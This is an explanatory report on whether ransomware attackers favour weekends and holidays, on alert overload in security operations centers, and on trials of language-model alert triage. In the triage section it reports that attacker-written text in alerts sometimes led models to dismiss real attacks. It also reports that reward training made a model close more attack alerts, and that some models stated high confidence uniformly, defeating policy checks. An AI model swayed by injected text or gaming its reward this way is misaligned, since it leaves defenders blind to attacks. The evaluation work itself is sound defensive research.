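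The evidence about Kaseya, an American software company, is weaker. On Friday, 2 July 2021, before the Independence Day weekend, the criminal group REvil exploited a flaw in a Kaseya program that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. The attack hit up to 1,500 businesses, and the Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 stores because its tills had stopped working.

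REvil may have timed the attack for the long weekend, but it also had a reason to hurry, because Kaseya was already working on a fix for the flaw, which Dutch researchers had reported in April. The attack began around midday Eastern time, so a count of attacks outside office hours would omit most of the American victims. The ransomware also spread automatically, which would have left even a fully staffed office little time to stop it. How much the holiday added to the damage is unknown.

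Over the Easter weekend of 2025, customers of the British retailer Marks & Spencer had trouble making contactless payments and collecting orders. The company later stopped taking online orders for 46 days and estimated the cost to its profits at about £300 million. Its chairman told Parliament that intruders broke in on 17 April, the day before Good Friday. The news site BleepingComputer reported that they broke in as early as February and encrypted systems on 24 April, an ordinary Thursday. A researcher could therefore count this as a holiday attack or a weekday attack, depending on which event they date. No public evidence shows that the attackers chose Easter.

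### What the surveys measured

Surveys by Semperis, which sells software that protects login systems, are a common source for the claim that attackers prefer weekends and holidays. For its *2024 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2024), a polling company questioned 900 IT and security professionals in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Of those whose organizations had faced ransomware in the past year, 86% reported an attack on a weekend or holiday, which is 72% of the whole sample.

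The 86% is a share of victims, not of attacks. Semperis' *2024 Ransomware Risk Report* (2024), based on the same survey, found that 74% of victims had suffered more than one attack. Weekends and ten weekday holidays make up about 31% of the year, so an organization attacked three times on random days has a 67% chance of being attacked at least once on a weekend or holiday.

Even so, chance cannot account for 86%. If every repeat victim and 31% of the others had suffered a weekend or holiday attack, the total would be only 82%. But some respondents may have counted attacks that began on a weekday and continued into a weekend. Mandiant's median time from break-in to encryption in 2023 was six days, and any six days in a row include a Saturday or Sunday.

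Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) surveyed 1,500 professionals in ten countries and gave a figure of 52% for ransomware attacks at weekends or on holidays. The report describes this as a share of attacks in one place and of targeted respondents in another, while the Semperis press release describes it as a share of all organizations surveyed.

If 52% is the share of attacks that came on weekends or holidays, it is well above the 31% expected by chance. But if it is the share of victims with at least one such attack, there may be no excess. In 2025, Semperis found that 73% of successfully attacked companies had been attacked more than once, and 31% at least three times. If the attacks were timed at random, about 51% of these companies would have had at least one on a weekend or holiday, counting three attacks for each company that had three or more.

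The fall from 86% to 52% also does not show that attackers changed their habits. The four countries in both surveys ranged from 50% to 56% in 2025, so adding other countries does not explain the drop. Respondents may have understood the question differently. Another survey, for the security company Cybereason, could not have revealed a preference for weekends because it included only people whose organizations had suffered a holiday or weekend attack. It is more useful as a measure of readiness. According to CBS News' *Businesses worried about cyberattacks during the holidays, report finds*, 36% of the 1,206 respondents had no specific contingency plan.

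Surveys are better suited to questions about staffing, since managers are likely to know who works on weekends. In 2025, 78% of respondents with a security operations center (SOC) cut its staff by half or more on weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. The most common reason was work-life balance (62%), while 47% said their organization was closed at those times and 29% had not expected an attack. The 2024 survey reported that 85% cut staff "by up to 50%" rather than by half or more, so the two years are not comparable.

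Semperis also found that 60% of attacks in the 2025 survey followed a merger, layoffs or another major corporate event. Such events may well distract staff, but to show that they raise the risk of attack, one would also need to know how many organizations that were not attacked had been through one.

### The hour of encryption

Investigators' records are better evidence of timing because they can show when encryption began. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, examined dozens of attacks from 2017 to 2019 and found that encryption started outside working hours in 76% of them. According to SecurityWeek, this meant weekends or between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. on weekdays, in the victim's time zone. Those times cover 118 of the 168 hours in a week, or 70%. If 60 attacks were timed at random, at least 76% would fall in those hours about one time in six.

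A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, the same share that FireEye found. The table therefore gives a range for any study that may have used either definition.

| What investigators timed | Share found | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on weekday nights, FireEye, 2017–2019 | 49% | 42% |
| Encryption at weekends, FireEye, 2017–2019 | 27% | 29% |
| Encryption outside working hours, Mandiant, 2023 | about 75% | 70–76% |
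| Encryption outside working hours, Sophos, 2026 report | 88% | 70–76% |
| Data theft outside working hours, Sophos, 2026 report | 79% | 70–76% |

In FireEye's data, the small excess of ransomware attacks outside working hours was entirely on weekday nights, and weekends had slightly fewer attacks than chance would predict. The split between nights and weekends comes from Security Affairs' *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours*. In 2023, Mandiant found encryption more evenly spread over the week than before, and Sadayappan and colleagues wrote that attackers seemed "less deliberate in their timing."

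Only the security company Sophos (2026) reported a clear excess of attacks outside working hours, with 88% of encryption starting then. Even in a sample of only 100 attacks, random timing would produce a share that high less than once in a hundred tries. The figure implies that encryption was two to three times as likely to start in a given hour outside the working week as in one within it. The share for data theft was 79%, which is much closer to chance, and some copies of the announcement give 65%. Intruders might well choose the hour for encryption more carefully because theft is easier to hide.

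Even if more attacks do happen at night, the attackers may not be choosing that time deliberately. An attacker who works from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Moscow is working from 3 a.m. to 11 a.m. in New York in summer. More than half of that shift falls before American offices open, which might help explain why most of Mandiant's 2023 cases began in the early morning. In London, the same shift runs from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. If attackers are deliberately choosing the night, European victims should be attacked at night as often as American victims are.

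FireEye said only that some attackers "possibly intentionally" struck after hours. According to ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours*, other attackers set the encryption to start when users did something specific. A program that starts when employees log off will tend to run in the evening, even if the attackers don't know when the security team goes home.

Vendors have a commercial interest in these numbers. Sophos recommends the round-the-clock monitoring it sells. Heinemeyer cites FireEye's old figure of 76% without stating the sample or dates, and concludes that only autonomous AI can remove the attacker's timing advantage. But in his own Christmas example, the software detected the attack and people failed to respond.

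ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* reports that 15% of the alerts recorded by the security company Arctic Wolf came at weekends, about half the share expected if alerts were spread evenly across the week. Ordinary work sets off many alerts, and people do less of it at weekends. If the same organizations had 27% of their ransomware attacks at weekends, and each attack set off the same number of alerts, a weekend alert would be about twice as likely as a weekday one to come from a ransomware attack. Fewer analysts might then be enough to check weekend alerts, though not to respond to an attack.

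### What weekend cover costs and achieves

In August 2021, after the attack on Kaseya and two other major attacks near American holidays, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned organizations about attacks on weekends and holidays. The agencies had no specific information about an attack on the coming Labor Day weekend. Their advice included naming staff who could be called in, keeping backups offline and searching for intruders in advance. Searching in advance is especially useful if intruders typically need several days between breaking in and encrypting files, because a search on Thursday can then prevent encryption on Saturday.

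Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or illness. Some organizations have a security team of only three or four people, a Semperis manager told Infosecurity Magazine (*Cybercriminals Exploit Weekend Lull to Launch Ransomware Attacks*).

Suppose a company already has someone on duty 40 hours a week and must hire 3.2 more people, at $100,000 a year each, to cover the other 128 hours. *The State of Ransomware 2025* (Adam, 2025), which summarizes a Sophos survey of 3,400 victims, reports that recovery from an attack cost an average of $1.53 million, excluding any ransom. At that cost, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they lowered the yearly chance of a ransomware attack by about 21 percentage points. A shared monitoring service costing $50,000 a year would need to lower it by about three. It may therefore be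 reasonable for a small company to leave its security operations center empty on Sundays, but going without any monitoring is harder to justify.

Evidence that monitoring services shorten attacks comes mostly from companies that sell them. In its report on attacks in 2024, Sophos compared customers of its round-the-clock service with organizations that had called for emergency help. In attacks without ransomware, intruders stayed a median of one day with the service's customers and 11.5 days with the other organizations. With ransomware, the medians were three days and four. The comparison probably overstates the service's benefit, because organizations that call for emergency help have often already suffered serious damage. It also does not isolate the effect of weekend cover.

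### When attackers do not need to sleep

Semperis (2026) announced in October that AI-driven attacks had increased, based on a survey described in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The 84% figure is uncertain because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, but attacks are clearly getting faster. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that in 2022 the group that broke into a network took a median of more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group, and that this delay had fallen sharply by 2025. Sophos found that intruders now take 3.4 hours to reach the server that controls an organization's logins.

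Faster attacks could make the day of the attack matter more or less, depending on how fast they are. Suppose a security team needs two hours to stop an attack on a weekday and 12 hours on a Sunday. It can stop a three-day attack whenever it starts. It can stop a six-hour attack on a weekday but not on a Sunday, so the attacker gains by waiting for Sunday. It can't stop a one-hour attack on either day, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Some attacks are already faster than that. In several of Mandiant's 2023 cases, encryption began less than five minutes after the break-in.

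AI agents that attack at all hours would remove the effect of the attackers' working day on when attacks happen. If the agents struck as soon as they were ready, the share of ransomware encryption outside working hours should fall toward the 70% to 76% expected by chance. If it stayed near 88%, deliberate timing would become a more convincing explanation. An agent can also wait in hundreds of networks with little effort and start encrypting them all on Christmas Eve, when the victims would be competing for the few incident responders still at work.

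## Studies of alert overload in security operations centers

The security team in the Christmas Day attack had fallen behind before the holiday began. This can happen at any time of year if alerts arrive faster than analysts can examine them.

### From detection rule to decision

Security software usually creates an alert when a new log record or piece of network traffic matches a detection rule, which describes suspicious activity. A central system collects these alerts along with those from other tools. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next. A first-line analyst, typically junior, looks up the machines involved and checks for related alerts and evidence that an attack succeeded. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a second-line analyst, who investigates further and may block traffic or disable an account. A security operations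 center (SOC) that works for outside customers often has to ask the customer to make these changes.

Queues can form at each of these handovers, but the first line receives by far the most alerts. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules at nine organizations. At one organization, the first line could handle about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number that arrived, and passed about five of them to the second line.

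A team that receives 300 alerts a day and can examine only 300 has no spare capacity. If 600 alerts arrive on Monday, 300 are still waiting on Tuesday morning, and every later alert waits a full day. The backlog remains until the analysts work overtime, examine alerts less carefully or receive fewer of them.

### What "99% false positives" meant

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. The study describes SOCs before they used language models, and only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning.

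The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of alerts were false positives and added, "we still have to look at them." Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another found one in 50 of every 200.

Analysts also used "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the rule is wrong. One SOC's customer sold a "drop table," apparently a kind of folding table, and each sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. At other times the rule correctly detects something the organization has good reason to allow, which analysts call a benign trigger. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will find them at many companies that still need them for old programs. Both kinds are false alarms in the sense used so far, because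 there is no attack.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded, based on analysts' experience rather than a count, that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. A better rule could avoid flagging the sale of a table, but no rule can identify an activity as approved unless someone tells the SOC about it. One team investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that it came from a newly installed security tool.

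### Four years of alerts at one center

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted the alerts at an American supercomputing center with more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. Between 2018 and 2022 its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts. They sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onward by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
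|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

Security companies that the center had hired to test its defenses caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it.

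The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one attack. Three attacks produced all 1,114 real alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million. The share of alerts that are real is therefore a poor measure of how often attacks succeed.

Software automatically blocked the source of 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day. Examining each one for five minutes would take more than 140 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Nine people can cope only by grouping many of the alerts and handling each group together. This is often sensible, because a single cause can set off thousands of alerts.

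### Why other analysts saw no major problem

For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said false positives were not a major issue. A more common complaint was not knowing which devices were on their network.

Part of the disagreement is probably over what "false positive" means. An analyst who counts only faulty alerts could truthfully call false positives a minor problem while spending most of the day on benign triggers. The studies also asked different questions, and false positives can be very common without being a SOC's biggest problem.

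Tuning, or adjusting rules to produce fewer unwanted alerts, probably explains much of the rest. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed tuned out false positives as they found them. Vermeer and colleagues likewise found that most of their interviewees were satisfied, and suggested that SOCs adjust their workload to fit their staff. A calm SOC may therefore have few false alarms because its rules are good or because it has stopped looking for some attacks. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real incidents.

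The type of SOC may also matter. Thirteen of the 18 people in the 2019 study worked for their own organization's SOC, compared with 11 of the 21 people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. In-house analysts can more easily ask a colleague what a machine is for. Some analysts who served outside customers said they felt pressure to report every doubtful alert because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

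### Correct decisions without good reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts make the right decisions, which neither set of interviews did. Twelve analysts at a European SOC each received six real cases from their own systems. They had 30 minutes and could not use AI, which they did not normally use at work. They judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), got nine wrong and skipped three.

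Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. Analysts gave 23 answers on the two cases with a real threat and wrongly dismissed the threat in four of them. Security software had already blocked both threats, so these mistakes might have done little harm in practice.

Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. In one case, 11 analysts recognized that software developers' network traffic was harmless, but just one gave a valid reason. Some said it felt normal, which is a risky test because an intruder will also try to look normal. A missing explanation also leaves the next analyst with less to work from. Still, Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

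They argue that the main difficulty is how SOCs present data, not how much there is. Their results offer some support, since nine analysts correctly judged a case with 31,518 logged events, the same number as for each of two cases with only two events. But every analyst judged the same six cases, so the study cannot show how accurate analysts would be with 300 alerts waiting.

### Does overload cause missed attacks?

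Surveys mostly measure how staff feel about alert overload. In a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff that Yang and colleagues cite, 51% felt their team was overwhelmed by alerts and 55% were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritize them. These answers are evidence of strain, but they don't show how many attacks the teams missed.

The best-known example of a missed warning is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection tool. The tool detected the intruders' program for stealing customers' card data, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

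Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff in Minneapolis may have been skeptical of the alert, while Kokulu and colleagues say the staff failed to act "for unknown reasons." The first line had noticed the alert and passed it on, so the failure came after that. One would need to know how many other escalated alerts the Minneapolis staff had that day, and what they did with them, to blame overload.

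The evidence from the supercomputing center is better, and most of it suggests that overload did not cause missed attacks. The SOC detected seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 through relevant alerts, including one on a day with about 164,000 alerts. It learned of the other four from users or other sources. Gaps in detection meant that those four raised no relevant alert, so analysts had not ignored any. However, the 11 include only attacks that someone eventually discovered, and there could be others among the 3.4 million unexplained alerts.

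Overload might also delay a response without causing a miss. In November 2021 an intruder entered one of the center's database servers at 03:42 through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst cut off the server until 07:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine sets off 0.14 in four hours. The records do not show whether the delay came from the volume of other alerts or from having fewer staff at night.

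The most direct test of alert overload would show analysts the same attacks among different numbers of false alarms. *SAIBERSOC* describes one way to do this, by inserting artificial attacks into two setups that differ only in how many false alarms they display. But *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a free platform for such experiments, notes that researchers have published few quantitative studies of analysts' performance.

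Some indirect evidence comes from another experiment that Moosmann and colleagues describe, in which four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and judged 36 of 40 (90%) correctly. The analysts who had about five minutes per case judged 83% correctly, but the alerts and methods were different. Kersten and colleagues tested ten first-line analysts on 200 alerts and reported that those who followed a structured process were 2.5 times more likely to judge an alert accurately. Better working methods can therefore improve accuracy without reducing the number of alerts.

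### Tuning and its blind spots

Overload can also cause misses by leading a SOC to silence its own rules. All 17 people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed judged a rule partly by how many alerts it produced, and only three named missed attacks as a main concern. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time immediately, whereas nobody may ever learn of a missed attack. One organization tests new rules on its largest customers' traffic and treats the absence of alerts as a good sign, although a rule that could never detect anything would also produce no alerts.

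If a rule is too noisy, the SOC can switch it off or add an exclusion (also called a suppression rule) that makes it ignore a particular harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

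An analyst can solve a problem quickly by adding an exclusion, but removing it later requires someone to find out why it exists and whether the reason still applies, which is usually nobody's job. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique.

An exclusion is most dangerous when an attacker can imitate the harmless activity it exempts. Many exclusions identify a trusted program by its file name or location. An intruder with no special privileges could match 64% of these by choosing the right name. A SOC may change the public rules before using them, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not count attacks that exploited such gaps. But they cite an earlier test in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network.

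Exclusions can still be worth the risk. Suppose a rule gives 1,000 false alarms a year, each takes five minutes to check, and an exclusion removes 900 of them. That saves 75 hours, or $3,750 at $50 an hour. If a successful attack costs $1.5 million, the exclusion saves money on average as long as it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 0.25 percentage points. It may lower that chance if analysts use the time to catch other attacks. A SOC can only guess at the added risk, though it can easily measure the hours saved.

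Merging alerts also has a drawback. If someone scanned 200 machines at the supercomputing center, the monitor produced a single alert that did not list the machines. Analysts could recover the list from separate connection logs, but the center kept those for only two years.

### What an attacker gains from a flood

An attacker can also create the overload. *RADAMS* calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, because it exhausts people's attention instead of a computer's capacity. In the earlier example of a team with no spare capacity, 300 extra alerts would delay every later one by a day. Some attacks take only hours, so they could finish before anyone read the alerts they triggered.

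A flood of alerts can also disable the monitoring system. One organization told Vermeer and colleagues that a supplier had added a rule flagging an outdated file-sharing method that many companies still used, and the resulting alerts "broke everything." That flood was accidental, but a deliberate one might do the same. If analysts respond by excluding those alerts, the attacker may benefit for years after the flood ends.

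An attacker who causes a flood of alerts risks attracting attention. The 1,100 alerts from the database server made it stand out, and an analyst who groups alerts by machine could dismiss or investigate them all together. An attacker can avoid this risk by waiting for a flood that other people cause. Alerts at the supercomputing center peaked in early 2022, partly because many outsiders were scanning for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software.

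Ranking alerts by how unusual they are could make a flood of alerts less useful as cover for an attack. Yang and colleagues found that all three successful attacks after December 2020 had set off rare combinations of alerts, which would stand out even among thousands of routine ones. Three attacks are too few to show how often this method would miss one, and it cannot detect an attack that raises no alert.

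## Tests of AI systems that sort security alerts

A team with more alerts than it can examine would catch up quickly if software first closed the false ones. Vendors and researchers are testing large language models for this job because a model can read an alert and look up related records much as a first-line analyst does.

### How a language model triages an alert

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor. The model receives an alert, for example about a login from an unusual place, and uses a fixed set of search tools to look up the user's record, the computer involved and the account's recent activity. One check escalates the alert if two logins were more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have traveled between them in time. If any check escalates the alert, it goes to an analyst. Otherwise the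 system marks it as needing no action, even when there was too little evidence to decide.

Splitting the work among several cooperating copies of the model cut the reported false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% but raised the median time per alert from 45 to 152 seconds. Wei and colleagues define that rate in terms of wrong decisions to take no action, so it is unclear whether the rate measures false alarms or misses.

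Ordinary program code around the model can enforce a policy that the model cannot change. The policy may let the model read records but not alter them, forbid it from closing the most serious alerts, or require a minimum confidence before it closes any alert.

### Ten false alarms a day

The most detailed test of such a policy is in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which simulates a company based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of logs, which record about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, such as the misuse of a stolen login session, and harmless activity that resembles these attacks.

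Canale assumed that analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day and measured the share of attacks that each system found within that limit. With no limit on false alarms, simple detection rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Even with a limit of 100 a day, they found only 1%. Better systems combined weak signals about the same person or machine into a risk score and raised an alert when the score was high enough.

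Canale then gave these alerts to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. Each model saw up to 25 of the events behind an alert, along with information about the people and devices involved. It could close an alert by labeling it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
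| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Flash-lite with a stricter policy | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, by closing every alert about them. No answer cited an event missing from the record, so invented evidence did not cause these misses. Without the tables that link people to their devices and accounts, flash-lite missed even more attacks without removing more false alarms.

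Extra training can make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending one to an analyst, −1 for closing an attack, and 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and escalating earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier cost-loss example, the defender should respond when p is as low as 2%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen before. Afterward, the share was higher in all six training runs, ranging from 43% to 86%. Canale suspects the reward caused this but could not confirm it.

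### What a fixed policy protects

Canale's complete system applies its policy before the model acts. The policy sends rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts. Gemini 4 may close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

Over three simulated two-day periods, the stages before Gemini 4 found 127 of 209 attacks, or 61%, with 17.8 false alarms a day. Of the attacks found, 102 reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output. Gemini 4 forwarded the other 25 to them and cut false alarms to 5.8 a day.

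The model had nonetheless closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open, so none was lost. A SOC whose tools raise only one alert per attack would not have this protection. In three new simulations, the system kept 57% of attacks, again with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model lost four attacks.

In the first three simulations, the system missed 39% of attacks. None of these reached the triage model, so a better model could not have caught them. Most were of types added after Canale had tuned the detection rules. The system found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used for tuning, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types added later.

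A larger company also makes detection harder. When Canale multiplied the employees and their activity by ten, the share of attacks that one detection method found within a budget of ten false alarms fell from 62% to 32%. The computing needed per event stayed the same, but there was ten times as much harmless activity to draw analysts' attention away from each attack. The budget stayed fixed, although a company ten times the size would probably employ more analysts.

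The simulation also makes detection easier in other ways. It contains about 49 attacks a day against 200 people, far more than a real company would face, and every system keeps complete logs. Canale also tried the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a known test intrusion. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the methods found the intruders only once, though they had just one kind of log.

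Alerts often contain text that the attacker wrote, such as a file name, and this text can influence the model's verdict. It sometimes led Canale's models to close alerts about real attacks, although they were told to treat it as untrusted. A policy based on the model's confidence reduces this risk only if that confidence reflects how likely the verdict is to be right. The small models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 every time, so they always met the policy's confidence requirement. A rule that sends high-risk alerts to analysts does not depend on what the model writes.

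### Why benchmark scores differ

AI models have scored much higher on other tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic needed to judge it. On a set of 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On a second set of five attacks and 30 false alarms, GPT-5's only mistake was to miss one of the attacks.

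*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, ALERT-BENCH, in which the model starts with only an alert and must search a working log system for evidence. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. They tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common methods, such as searching step by step or having the model review its own answer. Every method missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

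Many misses followed searches that found nothing. With the step-by-step method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. Self-review made the results worse. In one method, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

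Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that could close an alert only after finding evidence of harmless activity or completing a thorough search. Separate copies of the model proposed, challenged and judged each verdict. With the same GPT-4.1, the system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks.

Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, which makes this result less impressive. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts, with no false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted their instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. A second scenario, with different attacks and no further adjustments, is better evidence. There the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised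 two false alarms.

The two benchmarks used different models and alerts, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from having to search. But Tsegai and colleagues held the model constant in their own comparison, and the procedure accounted for most of the difference between missing 40% and missing 3%.

High scores on balanced tests are also a poor guide to how many false alarms analysts would see. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services. By the company's figures, the agent caught 97.1% of 475 simulated attacks and dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. Of the alerts it escalated, 84% were real attacks, but that share was so high because attacks made up 60% of the test. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, the same agent would escalate about 275 alerts for each attack it caught.

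GPT-5's error rate on false alarms is also uncertain. It dismissed all 80 false alarms in SIABench, but a model that wrongly escalates 3.7% of false alarms would have a 5% chance of the same result. If one alert in 1,000 were real, that model would escalate about 37 false alarms for each attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of 119 publications, calls for benchmarks that better represent working SOCs.

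### When triage leaves the defender better off

Whether losing 31% of attacks is acceptable depends on how many the team would have missed anyway. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, one of them from a real attack, and has time to examine 300 at five minutes each. Real volumes can be higher. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), six rules in one company's security tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week that included a simulated attack.

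The table applies Canale's results for triage without a strict policy, rounding the removal of false alarms to 90%.

| | Alerts examined per day | Analyst hours per day | Attacks examined per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triage, 300 alerts chosen at random | 300 | 25 | 30 |
| Triage by flash-lite | 100 | 8 | 56 |
| Triage by Gemini 4 | 101 | 8 | 69 |
| No triage, every alert examined | 1,000 | 83 | 100 |

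This team is better off with either model, even though Gemini 4 closes 31 attacks in 100 days. Triage helps a team if the share of attacks that the model keeps is larger than the share of alerts that the team could examine without it, regardless of how common attacks are. With Gemini 4 the break-even point is 69%, so a team that could already examine 700 of its 1,000 alerts would see slightly fewer attacks by using it.

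Whether the model helps depends on how the team chooses its 300 alerts. If a good risk score put 80% of attacks among the top 300, the team would do better to work down that list than to let Gemini 4 close alerts. A team that uses the model could spend the time it saves checking a random sample of the closed alerts. Checking 199 a day would recover about seven of the 31 missed attacks.

For a team with enough staff to examine every alert, triage frees 75 hours a day, worth $3,750 at $50 an hour, but misses 0.31 attacks a day. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than about $12,000 on average. If attacks were 100 times rarer, the limit would be about $1.2 million.

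People would also dismiss some of the attacks they examine, as analysts did in the experiments described earlier. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that if reviewers recognize 90% of attacks, having them review every alert instead of about one in eight would cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7% but lower detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. If analysts are equally accurate with and without triage, their mistakes do not change the break-even point. They may be more accurate after triage, because people detect more targets when targets are more common. Gemini 4 would raise the share of real alerts from one in 1,000 to one in 146.

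### Trials with analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the largest controlled trial, and it comes from a vendor. It tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 security analysts judged 25 emails, some with the product's help and some without. The product closes emails it labels harmless, and Bono calculated what would happen if analysts saw only the rest.

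By Microsoft's figures, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of the emails are malicious. The figure was 3.1 times for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is correct for 80% of the emails it flags, when 20% of all emails are malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reviewing the emails that the agent had closed. Real attacks make up a far smaller share of most kinds of security alerts.

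The evidence on missed attacks is less clear. Analysts without the agent recognized 79% of the malicious emails, while those with the 80% agent recognized 70%. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap from nine percentage points to four. Bono found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the agent saved time without reducing protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

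Bono also planted mistakes to see whether analysts would catch them. When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono argues that having people review emails the agent considers harmless is therefore of little use. But the analysts who saw the wrong labels caught 54% of the agent's misses, and none would have been caught if the emails had been closed automatically.

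In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant in a university's security operations center, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, but it could not close a case or change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases over three months and kept its verdict in 67% of them.

Many of the disagreements came from missing local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. In 15 of the 26, the alert was about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often use such services, but the assistant had no record showing this. In seven other cases, the assistant labeled the activity malicious and the analyst found it harmless. Banstola and colleagues considered only one of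 those a clear error by the assistant.

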